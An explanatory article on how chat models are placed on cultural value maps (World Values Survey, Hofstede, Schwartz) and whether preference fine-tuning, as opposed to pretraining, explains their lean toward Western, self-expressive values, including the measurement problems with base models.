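# Does preference fine-tuning push language models toward one region of cultural value space?

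## How chat models are trained and how cultural values are scored

A large language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer requests rather than merely continue a text. In recent years, researchers have given these assistants the questionnaires that social scientists use to compare countries' values. The questions include how important God is in your life, whether most people can be trusted, and how important it is to have a boss you can respect. Researchers score the models' answers the same way as people's, which gives each model a position among the countries. Most chat models score close to rich Western countries.

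A common explanation is preference fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from judgements about which of two or more answers is better. If the people who make the judgements share an outlook, the model may pick it up from them. This is plausible, but a finished model's position on a chart of values does not show that training moved it there. Showing that requires a comparison with the base model, the version trained only to predict text, which may already have been near Sweden. Even if the model did move, this comparison cannot show which kind of training was responsible, because the base model goes through more than one kind to become an assistant.

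In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put ten survey questions to five successive OpenAI models and found that GPT-3.5-turbo gave much more secular answers than GPT-3. OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers suggest that bias in this feedback may have contributed to the shift. That is possible, but the version of GPT-3 in their study, text-davinci-002, was not a base model, since OpenAI had already tuned it on example answers. GPT-4's answers were back near the world average on the same axis, and the researchers conjecture that a rule-based reward offset the human raters' bias. Nobody can check either conjecture with only finished models to compare.

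### What each training stage learns from

To make a base model, the developer has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) throughout a huge collection of text. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. This is repeated trillions of times and is the only training signal, so nothing marks a text as good, true or polite. A base model can therefore produce text reflecting many outlooks, and which one appears depends heavily on the words that precede the answer. Given only a survey question, it may produce an answer, or it may continue with another question, as in a questionnaire. Researchers often avoid this problem by reading the probability of each answer option directly.

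Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on different text. People, or increasingly another model, write example conversations in which a request gets a good answer, and the model learns to reproduce those answers token by token. Training treats every token of these answers as correct and includes no examples of bad answers. Values can enter through the choice of writers and the instructions they follow. If the examples respond to contested moral questions with a balanced survey of opinions, the model learns to do the same before preference fine-tuning begins.

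Preference fine-tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a judge picks the best. The judge may be a paid rater, an ordinary user, or another model that applies written principles. The resulting data rank these answers against each other but don't include an ideal answer.

There are two main ways to train on such data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that judges preferred. The chat model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It works on the compared pairs themselves and raises the probability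 of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the earlier model as the reference. (The mathematics comes later, with the training experiments.)

In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that no judge saw, so a slight bias among the judges can carry over to subjects they never considered. Training may also reduce the variety of values a model expresses. Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, note that the usual methods tend to learn average preferences and lose the variation between contexts. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. If 60 per cent of judges prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another, the majority's answer gets the higher score, and enough optimisation can make it nearly the only answer the chat model gives.

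Developers usually go back and forth between these stages rather than running each once. Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. Post-training is all the training done after the base model, so differences between a published base model and its chat version reflect the combined effect of every post-training stage.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

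To chart the values of models, researchers most often use a map based on the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded. National teams have run the survey in waves since 1981, interviewing representative samples of the population, mostly face to face. The common questionnaire has about 250 questions, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*. A sister project, the European Values Study, asks the same key questions, and researchers combine the two into the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS). Inglehart developed the map with Christian Welzel of Leuphana University Lüneburg, and its 2023 edition covers 111 countries and societies, according to the university's *New World Values Survey* (2023).

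Inglehart and Welzel, in *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), describe the two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end value religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. People at the secular-rational end take the opposite view on all of these. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end prioritize economic and physical security, report less happiness, trust others less and tolerate outsiders less. People at the self-expression end care more about well-being, quality of life and having a say. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the horizontal axis a little differently, as the degree to which individuals plan their lives free of obligations to kin.

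Ten questions produce the map. Five of them mainly separate traditional from secular-rational publics:

- how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10
- how justifiable abortion is, from 1 to 10
- how proud the respondent is of his or her nationality
- whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing
- an "autonomy index" from the qualities that the respondent wants children to learn, where independence and determination count one way and obedience and religious faith the other

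The remaining five mainly separate survival from self-expression:

- how happy the respondent is
- whether most people can be trusted
- how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 to 10
- whether the respondent has signed a petition, might do so, or never would
- a "post-materialist index" from the two national aims that the respondent ranks highest out of four: keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech

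Ten answers become two coordinates by principal component analysis, a method for finding the few weighted sums that capture as much as possible of the variation in many variables. Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 individual responses and set out the steps. They standardised each question, that is, subtracted the average answer and divided by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale and a two-way choice count alike. The analysis then yielded two sets of weights, and a rotation of the axes made each question count heavily on one axis and lightly on the other as far as possible. Each respondent's standardised answers, multiplied by the weights and added up, gave two scores, PC1 and PC2. A last step stretches and shifts these to the scale of the published map:

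x = 1.81·PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61·PC2 − 0.01

Someone with PC1 = 1 and PC2 = −0.5 is at x = 2.19 and y = −0.815, well towards self-expression and somewhat towards tradition. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions, taken first within each survey year and then across years.

Tao and colleagues used the same weights to calculate coordinates for chat models. They told each model that it was "an average human being responding to the following survey question" and asked it the ten questions. They repeated this with nine other wordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", except for GPT-3, which got only the first. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so that the model nearly always returned its most probable answer. They then standardised the answers with the human means and standard deviations, applied the human weights,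 rescaled the results, and averaged them over the wordings. The models' answers don't affect the axes, which are based only on human responses.

Tao and colleagues found that the two components account for 39 per cent of the variation in individuals' answers to the ten questions. Between countries, the share is more than 70 per cent on key variables, according to the World Values Survey's *Values Change the World*. It is higher because averaging a country's answers cancels out most of the differences peculiar to individuals.

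The scale also depends on whether the analysis uses individual responses or country averages. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ran the analysis on the average answers of 88 countries and then used the same two rescaling formulas. Country averages vary less than individual answers. Suppose that answers to the God question have a standard deviation of 3 across individuals and 1.5 across country averages. A model that answers 3 points below the mean is then one standard deviation from the mean on the individual scale and two on the country scale. The same answers can therefore be further from the centre in one study than in another, so coordinates from the two kinds of map are not interchangeable.

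Inglehart and Welzel's predicted positions for 2005 put the United States at 1.81 on self-expression and −0.45 on secular-rational values, Sweden at 2.38 and 1.69, Uruguay at 0.67 and −0.31, and Egypt at −0.59 and −1.57. The straight-line distance from the United States is about 2.2 to Sweden, 2.6 to Egypt and 1.1 to Uruguay. English-speaking countries, especially the United States, are more traditional than their wealth would suggest. Western countries form a long strip down the right-hand side of the map, and a model near Sweden answers questions about God quite differently from one near the United States.

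### Hofstede's dimensions

In 1980, the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede published an analysis of questionnaires from IBM employees in 40 national subsidiaries. He compared people in the same occupations, so that nationality varied while the employer and kind of job stayed constant. He described four cultural dimensions, and two more were added later. Each country has one score per dimension, roughly between 0 and 100.

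| Index | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People accept and expect unequal power | People expect consultation and rough equality |
| Individualism | Ties are loose and people look after themselves | Groups protect members and expect loyalty |
| Masculinity | Competition and achievement | Care and quality of life |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Ambiguity is uncomfortable | Ambiguity is tolerable |
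| Long-term orientation | Thrift and preparation for the future | Attachment to the past and its norms |
| Indulgence | Free enjoyment of life | Restraint under strict norms |

The current instrument is the Values Survey Module 2013, or VSM13, with 24 questions on values and six on the respondent's background. Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page offers it free for research, which presumably has something to do with its popularity among computer scientists. Each index uses four of the 24 questions. Masoud and colleagues reproduce the formula for power distance:

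PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here m07 is the average answer to question 7 among respondents from one country, and so on. The question wording comes from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013). Respondents rate how important it is to have a boss who consults them (question 7) and a boss they can respect (question 2), from 1 for "of utmost importance" to 5 for very little or none. In question 20 they rate how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 for never to 5 for always. In question 23 they agree (1) or disagree (5) that nobody should have two bosses. The power distance score rises when respondents care little about being consulted, care a lot about having a boss they can respect, say that subordinates are often afraid to contradict their boss, and agree that nobody should have two bosses.

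Suppose one invented country averages 2.4 on question 7, 1.8 on question 2, 3.2 on question 20 and 2.4 on question 23. Its score is 35 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.8 + C, or 41 + C. A second invented country averages 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0 on the same questions, so its score is 35 × (−0.2) + 25 × (−0.6) + C, or −22 + C. The first country scores 63 points higher whatever the value of C. If C is 30, the scores are 71 and 8.

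The constant C shifts all the scores in a study up or down into a convenient range. It cancels out in a comparison between a base model and its tuned version, but not in a comparison between a model's score and a country's published score. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, set C to zero and got negative values, such as −42.5 for power distance when ChatGPT answered in English for an average Spaniard. They sensibly relied on rank correlations with the human scores instead of comparing levels.

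The large multipliers also make a model's scores jump if it answers each question only once. Its answers are whole numbers, so changing its answer to question 7 from 2 to 3 raises its power distance score by 35 points. A country's scores change more gradually because they are calculated from average answers, which move by fractions of a point.

The formula for individualism has the same form: 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C. The score rises when respondents place more importance on time for personal life (question 1) and interesting work (question 6), and less on job security (question 4) and a job that family and friends respect (question 9). So when a paper reports that a chat model is "individualist" on the VSM13, that label is based on the model's answers to these four questions about an ideal job.

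### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defines values in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that guide people across situations. He derives ten values from what every human group has to manage: the needs of the body, cooperation with others, and the survival of the group. In order around a circle, the values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence, and universalism, which is next to self-direction.

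The theory's main claim is about the order of the values around the circle. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action can serve both. For example, someone who pursues personal success (achievement) often gains authority over others (power). Values on opposite sides conflict because pursuing one gets in the way of the other, as when seeking novelty makes it harder to keep old customs. Two broader oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) versus self-transcendence (universalism, which is concern for all people, and benevolence, which is concern for those close to one). The boundaries between the ten values are drawn for convenience, and a later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19.

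The theory predicts that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlation with the others should fall step by step around the circle in both directions. In Schwartz's example, drawn from more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish correlated with universalism and hedonism, and disagreement correlated with conformity and tradition. The same pattern can be used to check whether changes in a language model's answers are coherent. If tuning makes the answers more universalist, it should also make them less power-seeking. A change that doesn't follow the order of the circle is hard to interpret as a change of values.

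The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of a person and mark how much that person is like them, rather than rating abstract words such as "equality". *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) includes the items "It is important to her to have a good time", for hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", for conformity. The questionnaire has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. In the 21-item version, as the German social science institute GESIS documents it, the options run from 1, "very much like me", to 6, "not like me at all". Two items measure each value, except universalism, which has three, and the score for a value is the average of its items. Researchers usually reverse the scale so that a higher score means the value is more important.

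Some people say that nearly every portrait resembles them, so researchers commonly subtract a respondent's average rating over all items from their score for each value. Suppose a respondent marks the two power items 4 and 5. Their average, 4.5, becomes 2.5 on the flipped scale. If her average over all 21 items is 4.2 on that scale, her score for power is −1.7. This score measures how much power matters to her compared with her other values.

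Schwartz found support for the circle in samples from 67 nations, and his later *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) extends this to 82 countries. The overview also reports that individuals differ a lot in their priorities, but that the average order of the ten values is similar in most societies, with benevolence usually at or near the top and power at or near the bottom. Ranking benevolence first and power last therefore doesn't make a chat model distinctively Western. Placing it near a particular group of countries requires the sizes of the gaps between values, which are small and harder to measure than the order.

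### What "one region" could mean

The claim that preference fine-tuning pushes models toward one region of value space can mean at least three things, each needing a different kind of evidence.

Moving toward one region can mean that tuned models from different developers end up close to one another and to the same countries. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, closeness is the distance between points. Researchers can establish this by testing only finished models, so the result doesn't show how the models got there.

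It can also mean a shared direction of movement. For example, one base model might start at (−0.5, 0.8) on the map and another at (1.0, −0.6). If tuning adds 0.7 to the first coordinate and 0.3 to the second for both, both models become more secular and more self-expressive, but the distance between them stays the same, at about 2 units, and they may not be near Sweden. Detecting this movement requires paired checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model from before and after a training stage. Models can also cluster tightly after tuning without moving in a shared direction, because their base models were already in the cluster.

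The third meaning is a loss of spread. A model can keep its average position while its answers bunch together, whether across repeated runs, across the people it simulates within one country, or across countries. Cao and colleagues describe bunching across countries. When ChatGPT answered in English on behalf of average Americans, Chinese, Germans, Japanese and Spaniards, the differences between the nationalities shrank and the answers leaned American. They had no base model for comparison, so their finding can't show whether tuning was the cause. For simulated people, the natural measure is the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of real people's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread.

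Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied, and this can look like a shift in its values. Suppose a base model gives "most people can be trusted" a probability of 55 per cent, and tuning raises it to 98 per cent. The most likely answer is the same, but averaged over many runs, the tuned model scores far higher on trust. Since trust counts towards self-expression, the model's point on the map moves to the right. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero records only the most likely answer, and so will see no change between the two models.

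## Where finished chat models land on the value maps

Most published placements use a model's default answers, the ones it gives when the prompt names no country, persona or culture. Tao and colleagues compared the default answers of their five OpenAI models with the survey results of 107 countries and territories, and measured the distances on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They list the nearest and farthest countries for four of the models:

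| Model | Nearest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58, Denmark 0.74 | Jordan 5.14 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97, New Zealand 0.98 | Jordan 4.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28, Iceland 0.31 | Jordan 4.34 |
| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21, Netherlands 0.45 | Jordan 4.10 |

Libya, Tunisia and Ghana were also among the farthest, so the models were most distant from the group that the map labels African-Islamic. All five models gave answers on the self-expression side. They varied more on the traditional to secular-rational axis, with no trend from older models to newer ones. Even the GPT-3 model in the study was tuned, so there is no untuned model to compare the others with.

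Atari, Xue and colleagues found a similar result with other psychological measures in *Which Humans?* (2023). According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary, the models' responses were outliers in the cross-cultural data and most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

Nguyen and Ahmad also repeated the map exercise in 2026 with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They could not place two of the models because Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer about abortion and homosexuality, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map. Their scores on the vertical axis varied widely, from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5-3B. The larger Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.60, about 4.6 units below the smaller version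 of the same Chinese model. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a model by as much as 2.4 units, so a single model's coordinates are not very reliable. The replication supports the claim that tuned models lean toward self-expression, which is weaker than the claim that they sit next to Sweden, since the same half of the map also includes Uruguay.

### Hofstede's dimensions

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave the VSM13 questionnaire to eight models, 50 times each, at the highest temperature so that the answers would vary. They compared each model with only six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. For each comparison, they added up the absolute differences between the model's six dimension scores and the country's, so a total of 90 means an average gap of 15 points per dimension.

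Five of the eight models were nearest to the United States: DeepSeek-V3.1 (52 points away), GPT-5 (87), DeepSeek-V3 (97), GPT-4.1 (108) and Claude Opus 4 (114). Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were nearest to Iran, at 68 and 89 points, and India and France were not much farther away. Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries.

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 may simply have middling scores, which is a more plausible explanation than GPT-4 having Iranian values. Adding up distances favours countries with middling scores. By the country scores reproduced in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), an imaginary respondent who scores 50 on all six dimensions is 70 points from India, 79 from Iran, 109 from the United States, 141 from Japan and 159 from China. China and Japan are hard for any model to get near because several of their scores are extreme. Middling scores don't explain the result for DeepSeek-V3.1,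 which is about half as far from the United States as the imaginary respondent.

The constant C in the formulas causes more trouble. Luther and Brown chose it so that the midpoint of their own results would be 50 on each dimension, which makes a model's score depend on which other models and prompts are in the study. Suppose a model's answers give 0 for power distance before the constant is added. If the results in one study run from −60 to 20, the constant is 70 and the model scores 70. If the results in another study run from −40 to 60, the constant is 40 and the model scores 40. The published scores are 80 for China and 40 for the United States, so the same answers place the model near China in the first study and level with the United States in the second.

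This may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 points from the United States in this study and 76 in the same researchers' *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), which used fewer surveys per model and compared six models with only the United States and China. The ranking of the two countries was more stable. In both studies, GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models were nearer to the United States than to China by default, and GPT-4 was nearer to China.

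### Both questionnaires on the same models

*LLMs and Cultural Values* allows a more direct comparison of the two instruments because the researchers asked the same ten models all 24 value questions from the VSM13 and 39 questions from the WVS. They asked the questions in 11 languages and tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. When given no instructions about perspective, the models sometimes answered as machines. GPT-4, for example, rated leisure as not at all important because an AI doesn't need any. For their main results, the researchers therefore told the models to reply as a human.

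*LLMs and Cultural Values* correlates each model's answers to 23 of the WVS questions with the average answers in 11 countries. A high correlation means that the model and the country's people rate the same items high and the same items low. Averaged over models and languages, the correlations are 0.75 with Germany, 0.73 with the United States, 0.71 with the Netherlands and 0.68 with Japan, whose respondents answer these questions much like Germans, Americans and Dutch people. Brazil comes next at 0.35, and India is last at 0.10. The 11 countries don't include Sweden or Finland, so this result can't confirm or refute the closeness to them on Tao and colleagues' map.

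The lean is easier to see in the questions on child-rearing, which ask respondents to choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home. Across the 11 countries, 28 per cent of people chose religious faith and 24 per cent chose obedience. The models chose faith 5 per cent of the time and obedience 6 per cent, even though some prompts told them to answer as, for example, an Egyptian. They chose independence 71 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for people, and determination 74 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people. These four qualities make up the autonomy index, so such answers push a model toward the secular-rational end of the map.

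The same models' Hofstede scores were much less distinctive. The researchers describe them as close to the midpoint on most dimensions, with a slight lean toward individualism and a stronger one toward accepting uncertainty. This midpoint is the middle of the range of arithmetically possible scores, which is very wide. Individualism can run from −280 to 280 before a constant is added, while China and the United States, at opposite ends of the study's 11 countries, are only 71 points apart. A model could therefore be near the midpoint and still be far from most countries. The researchers chose not to compare the models' score levels with those of countries because nobody has reported the constants used in the published country scores.

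The two instruments agree for some models and conflict for others. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are close to the United States on Hofstede's dimensions, and their WVS answers resemble those of German, American, Dutch and Japanese respondents. By contrast, GPT-4 is within one unit of Australia on the Inglehart–Welzel map but nearer to China than to the United States on Hofstede's dimensions. Llama 3.1 resembles Germany and the Netherlands on the WVS questions but Iran on the VSM13.

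The WVS placements deserve more weight because they compare models and people on the same questions without an unknown constant. But the conflict may be partly real, since the two questionnaires cover different subjects, and a model can give very liberal answers about abortion and unremarkable answers about bosses.

### Models from Chinese companies

Chinese models are mostly in the same part of these charts as other models, though they should be elsewhere if models took on the values of the country where their developers work. All four Chinese models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study were on the self-expression side. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, DeepSeek and Qwen had the same four closest countries as the American models. Luther and Brown tested DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 in English and Chinese, each with no country named, with the United States named, and with China named. Both models were nearer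 to the United States than to China in all six conditions, even when asked in Chinese to answer as a Chinese person.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 281 claims from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed. Each claim had a score from −2 to 2 on each relevant Hofstede dimension. Agreeing with the internship claim, for instance, counts toward low power distance. The American models answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese. On all six dimensions, the two pairs differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do, and the researchers conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they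 were developed.

That conclusion is too strong. The researchers kept only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed, then stretched the results to a scale from 0 to 100. This exaggerates the gap, but the direction matched in all six cases, which is still some evidence. The same four models also helped score the statements, with humans checking a sample.

Negru and colleagues get a different result when they use every relevant statement and look at the models one by one. On power distance, GPT-4.1 scored −0.10 and Qwen −0.04, while Llama scored −0.52 and DeepSeek −0.43, so each American model is closer to a Chinese model than to the other American one. Qwen fits the Chinese survey scores fairly well, but DeepSeek has low power distance and the highest indulgence of the four, the opposite of what the survey scores for China would predict.

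Tasks from cultural psychology don't show a clear national pattern either. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 with GPT-4o. In studies of people, East Asians tend to group things by relationship (a cow with grass), while Westerners tend to group them by category (a cow with a chicken). ERNIE 4.5 did not show the East Asian preference.

### Asking in other languages

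Changing the language of a prompt changes a model's answers, but rarely moves them toward the values of the people who speak that language. This is true even though much of the Danish text a model is trained on, for example, was written by Danes. The table gives correlations from *LLMs and Cultural Values*, averaged over the ten models. The first two columns of figures are for prompts in the local language that ask for a human's view. The last two are for English prompts that ask for the view of a person from the country in question.

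| Country | Local language: match with own people | Local language: match with Americans | Country named in English: match with own people | Country named in English: match with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
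| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

A model asked questions in Chinese answers much more like an American than like a Chinese person. On average, asking in a country's own language raised the match with that country by only 0.08 compared with asking in the other languages, but asking in Russian lowered the match with Russia.

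Some individual models are exceptions. Luther and Brown found that GPT-4.1 moved to within 89 points of China when they prompted it in Chinese. It was the only model in their study to match China closely under any prompt. Across their six models, switching from English to Chinese reduced the total distance to China by 15 per cent.

Models that are better at a language don't reliably match its speakers' values better. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma model and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked the models to imagine surveying several random people on a topic, rather than give their own opinions, then compared the shares of answers for and against with those in the WVS and its European counterpart. In the Gemma family, models with better language skills matched the speakers' values better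 in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models this held only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models did worse. A model's consistency from one prompt to the next predicted its match with human values better than its language skills did.

Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the answers were closer to American values than to those of the countries where the language is native. This was true of all six models in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The Dutch result seems to conflict with the table above, where Dutch prompts match Dutch people slightly better than Americans. The two studies used mostly different models and very different questions, and the Dutch and American survey answers are similar, so small differences in method could affect which country the answers match better.

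*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, also suggests that the effects of language do not follow cultural lines in any simple way. It compared 16 prompt languages on 14 topics and found that the same language could shift answers one way on one topic and the opposite way on another. When the researchers grouped the languages by how they shifted answers, the groups barely matched standard maps of civilisations. Across 330 ways of doing the analysis, the median adjusted Rand index was 0.03, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

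### Naming a country

Telling a model which country's view to take has a larger effect. Tao and colleagues told each model that it was a person born and living in a given country, for each of the 107 countries. The average distance between the model's answers and the country's position fell from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o and from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4. The older models improved less (GPT-3.5-turbo went from 3.35 to 2.83). For Jordan, the distance with GPT-4o fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

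Naming a country in the prompt made the match worse for some countries, which the average doesn't show. For Finland, the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the country's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The distance also rose for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra. GPT-4o's default answers were close to Finland's, but evidently not because the model represents Finnish values accurately.

Similarly, when Luther and Brown named France in the prompt, the models' total distance from France grew by 14 per cent, and all eight ended up nearer to the United States. Overall, naming the right country brought seven of the eight models closer to it, but Llama 3.1 moved 27 per cent further away. In their study of the United States and China, naming China in an English prompt cut the total distance to China by 30 per cent, twice the effect of asking in Chinese. The models were still about 158 points from China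 on average, roughly as far as the imaginary respondent who scores 50 on everything.

The table above shows the same limit on the WVS questions. When asked in English for an Indian person's view, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers and 0.20 with Indians'. Only prompts for an Arab perspective moved the models well away from their usual group, and those answers resembled Iranians' (0.67) more than Egyptians' (0.48).

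Models are better at ranking countries on a single question than at reproducing one country's whole profile. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models' scores for the named countries correlated with the real scores at 0.78 on individualism but only 0.37 on masculinity. Japan has by far the highest masculinity score of the 11 countries, yet the models scored it slightly below average. Luther and Brown also found persistently low scores for Japan.

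*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found a further weakness when models were asked how people in a named country answered in a particular wave of the WVS. The models were better on differences between countries than on how a country had changed over time.

Prompts that name a country test a model's knowledge and assumptions about a nationality, and some of the assumptions are crude. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person about an ideal job, described running bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. A model can have this kind of knowledge whatever its default answers are. GPT-4o can imitate Jordanian answers well, so training has not erased the information, but most users never mention their nationality and so get the default answers.

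### Explanations without a base model

None of these surveys includes a base model, so they can't show whether the default comes from pretraining text or from tuning, and the researchers' explanations differ. Tao and colleagues suggest English prompts, skewed training text or the values of an American development team as possible causes. Luther and Brown attribute the lean to training data. Negru and colleagues think instruction tuning and alignment are the more plausible source, because the web is too large and varied for developers to manipulate deliberately. But even without manipulation, a model may have this lean before any tuning if most of its training text is English-language writing from rich countries.

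Rystrøm and colleagues proposed using Danish prompts to test whether a model's values come from pretraining or post-training. The prompts should bring out Danish values if the values come from pretraining text, and American values if they come from post-training, which is mostly in English. The results were split, with three of six models leaning American in Danish. Even a consistent result would have been ambiguous, because a model answering in Danish can carry over what it learned from English pretraining text.

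The similarity between Chinese and American models fits both explanations too. Their developers may have pretrained them on much of the same web text, or tuned them on similar example answers and judgements of quality.

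## Base and tuned versions of the same model compared

The direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to ask the base and tuned versions of a model the same questions. Outsiders can do this only when a developer publishes both versions. Most published pairs come from Meta's Llama, with others from Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and 01.AI's Yi, and most are small by current standards. OpenAI has not released the base versions of the GPT models whose answers were close to those of Sweden and Finland, so the evidence below comes from these other developers' models.

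### Getting survey answers from a base model

A base model only continues text, so the researcher has to write a prompt that an answer would naturally follow. One method is to show the model several questions with answers, then a new question, and read what it writes next. The other is to end the prompt just before the answer and read the probability the model assigns to each option.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used the second method. Their prompt presents the question and its lettered options as a message from a human to an assistant. It then starts the assistant's reply and stops after an opening bracket, where the next token should be a letter. If the letters A to D get probabilities of 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, dividing each by their total of 0.40 gives a distribution of 50, 12.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent. Probabilities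 a hundred times smaller would give the same distribution, even though the model would have put almost all its probability on tokens other than these four letters.

Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, calculated the probability of each answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This can put long answers at a disadvantage. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token answer gets 0.25 and a one-token answer gets 0.5. The model then seems to prefer an opinion only because it takes fewer tokens to express.

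Some base models don't give usable answers even with careful wording and worked examples. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, asked base models to choose between two actions in everyday moral dilemmas, trying at least 20 prompts per model. With the best prompt, the base version of Llama 2 70B chose "Action 1" in all 30 dilemmas it was given. The base version of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, repeated the prompt instead of choosing. Only the base version of Llama 3 70B gave usable answers.

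The two versions of Llama 3 got different prompts. The tuned version got a plain instruction, while the base version first saw four dilemmas with the choices filled in. In one, a park ranger approaches campers who are breaking the rules rather than reporting them to a supervisor. Such examples show the model the format, but they also reflect somebody's values, and a base model may imitate both.

### Where random answers land

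The scoring formulas give meaningless answers a cultural position anyway. Suppose a base model picks at random among the five options on every question of the VSM13, the questionnaire for Hofstede's dimensions. Over many runs, its average on each question approaches 3. The formula for power distance then gives

PDI = 35(3 − 3) + 25(3 − 3) + C = C

The other five indices have the same form, so each also equals its constant. A model that always picks the first option gets the same scores, because the differences between its answers are also zero. If the researcher has set the constants to 50, both models score the same as the imaginary respondent who scores 50 on everything, which puts them 70 points from India and 109 from the United States.

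If tuning then taught the model to handle the questionnaire, and it gave exactly the answers of an average American, the comparison would show a move of 109 points, away from India and to the position of the United States, even though the base model never had Indian values. The American answers might even come from pretraining, if the base model had absorbed them but could not express them in this format.

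With only a few runs, a model that answers at random can get almost any power distance score. A random choice from 1 to 5 has a variance of 2, so the score from a single run has a variance of 35² × 4 + 25² × 4, or 7,400. Its standard deviation is 86 points, about twice the gap between the published scores of China and the United States. Averaging over 50 runs reduces the standard deviation to 12 points.

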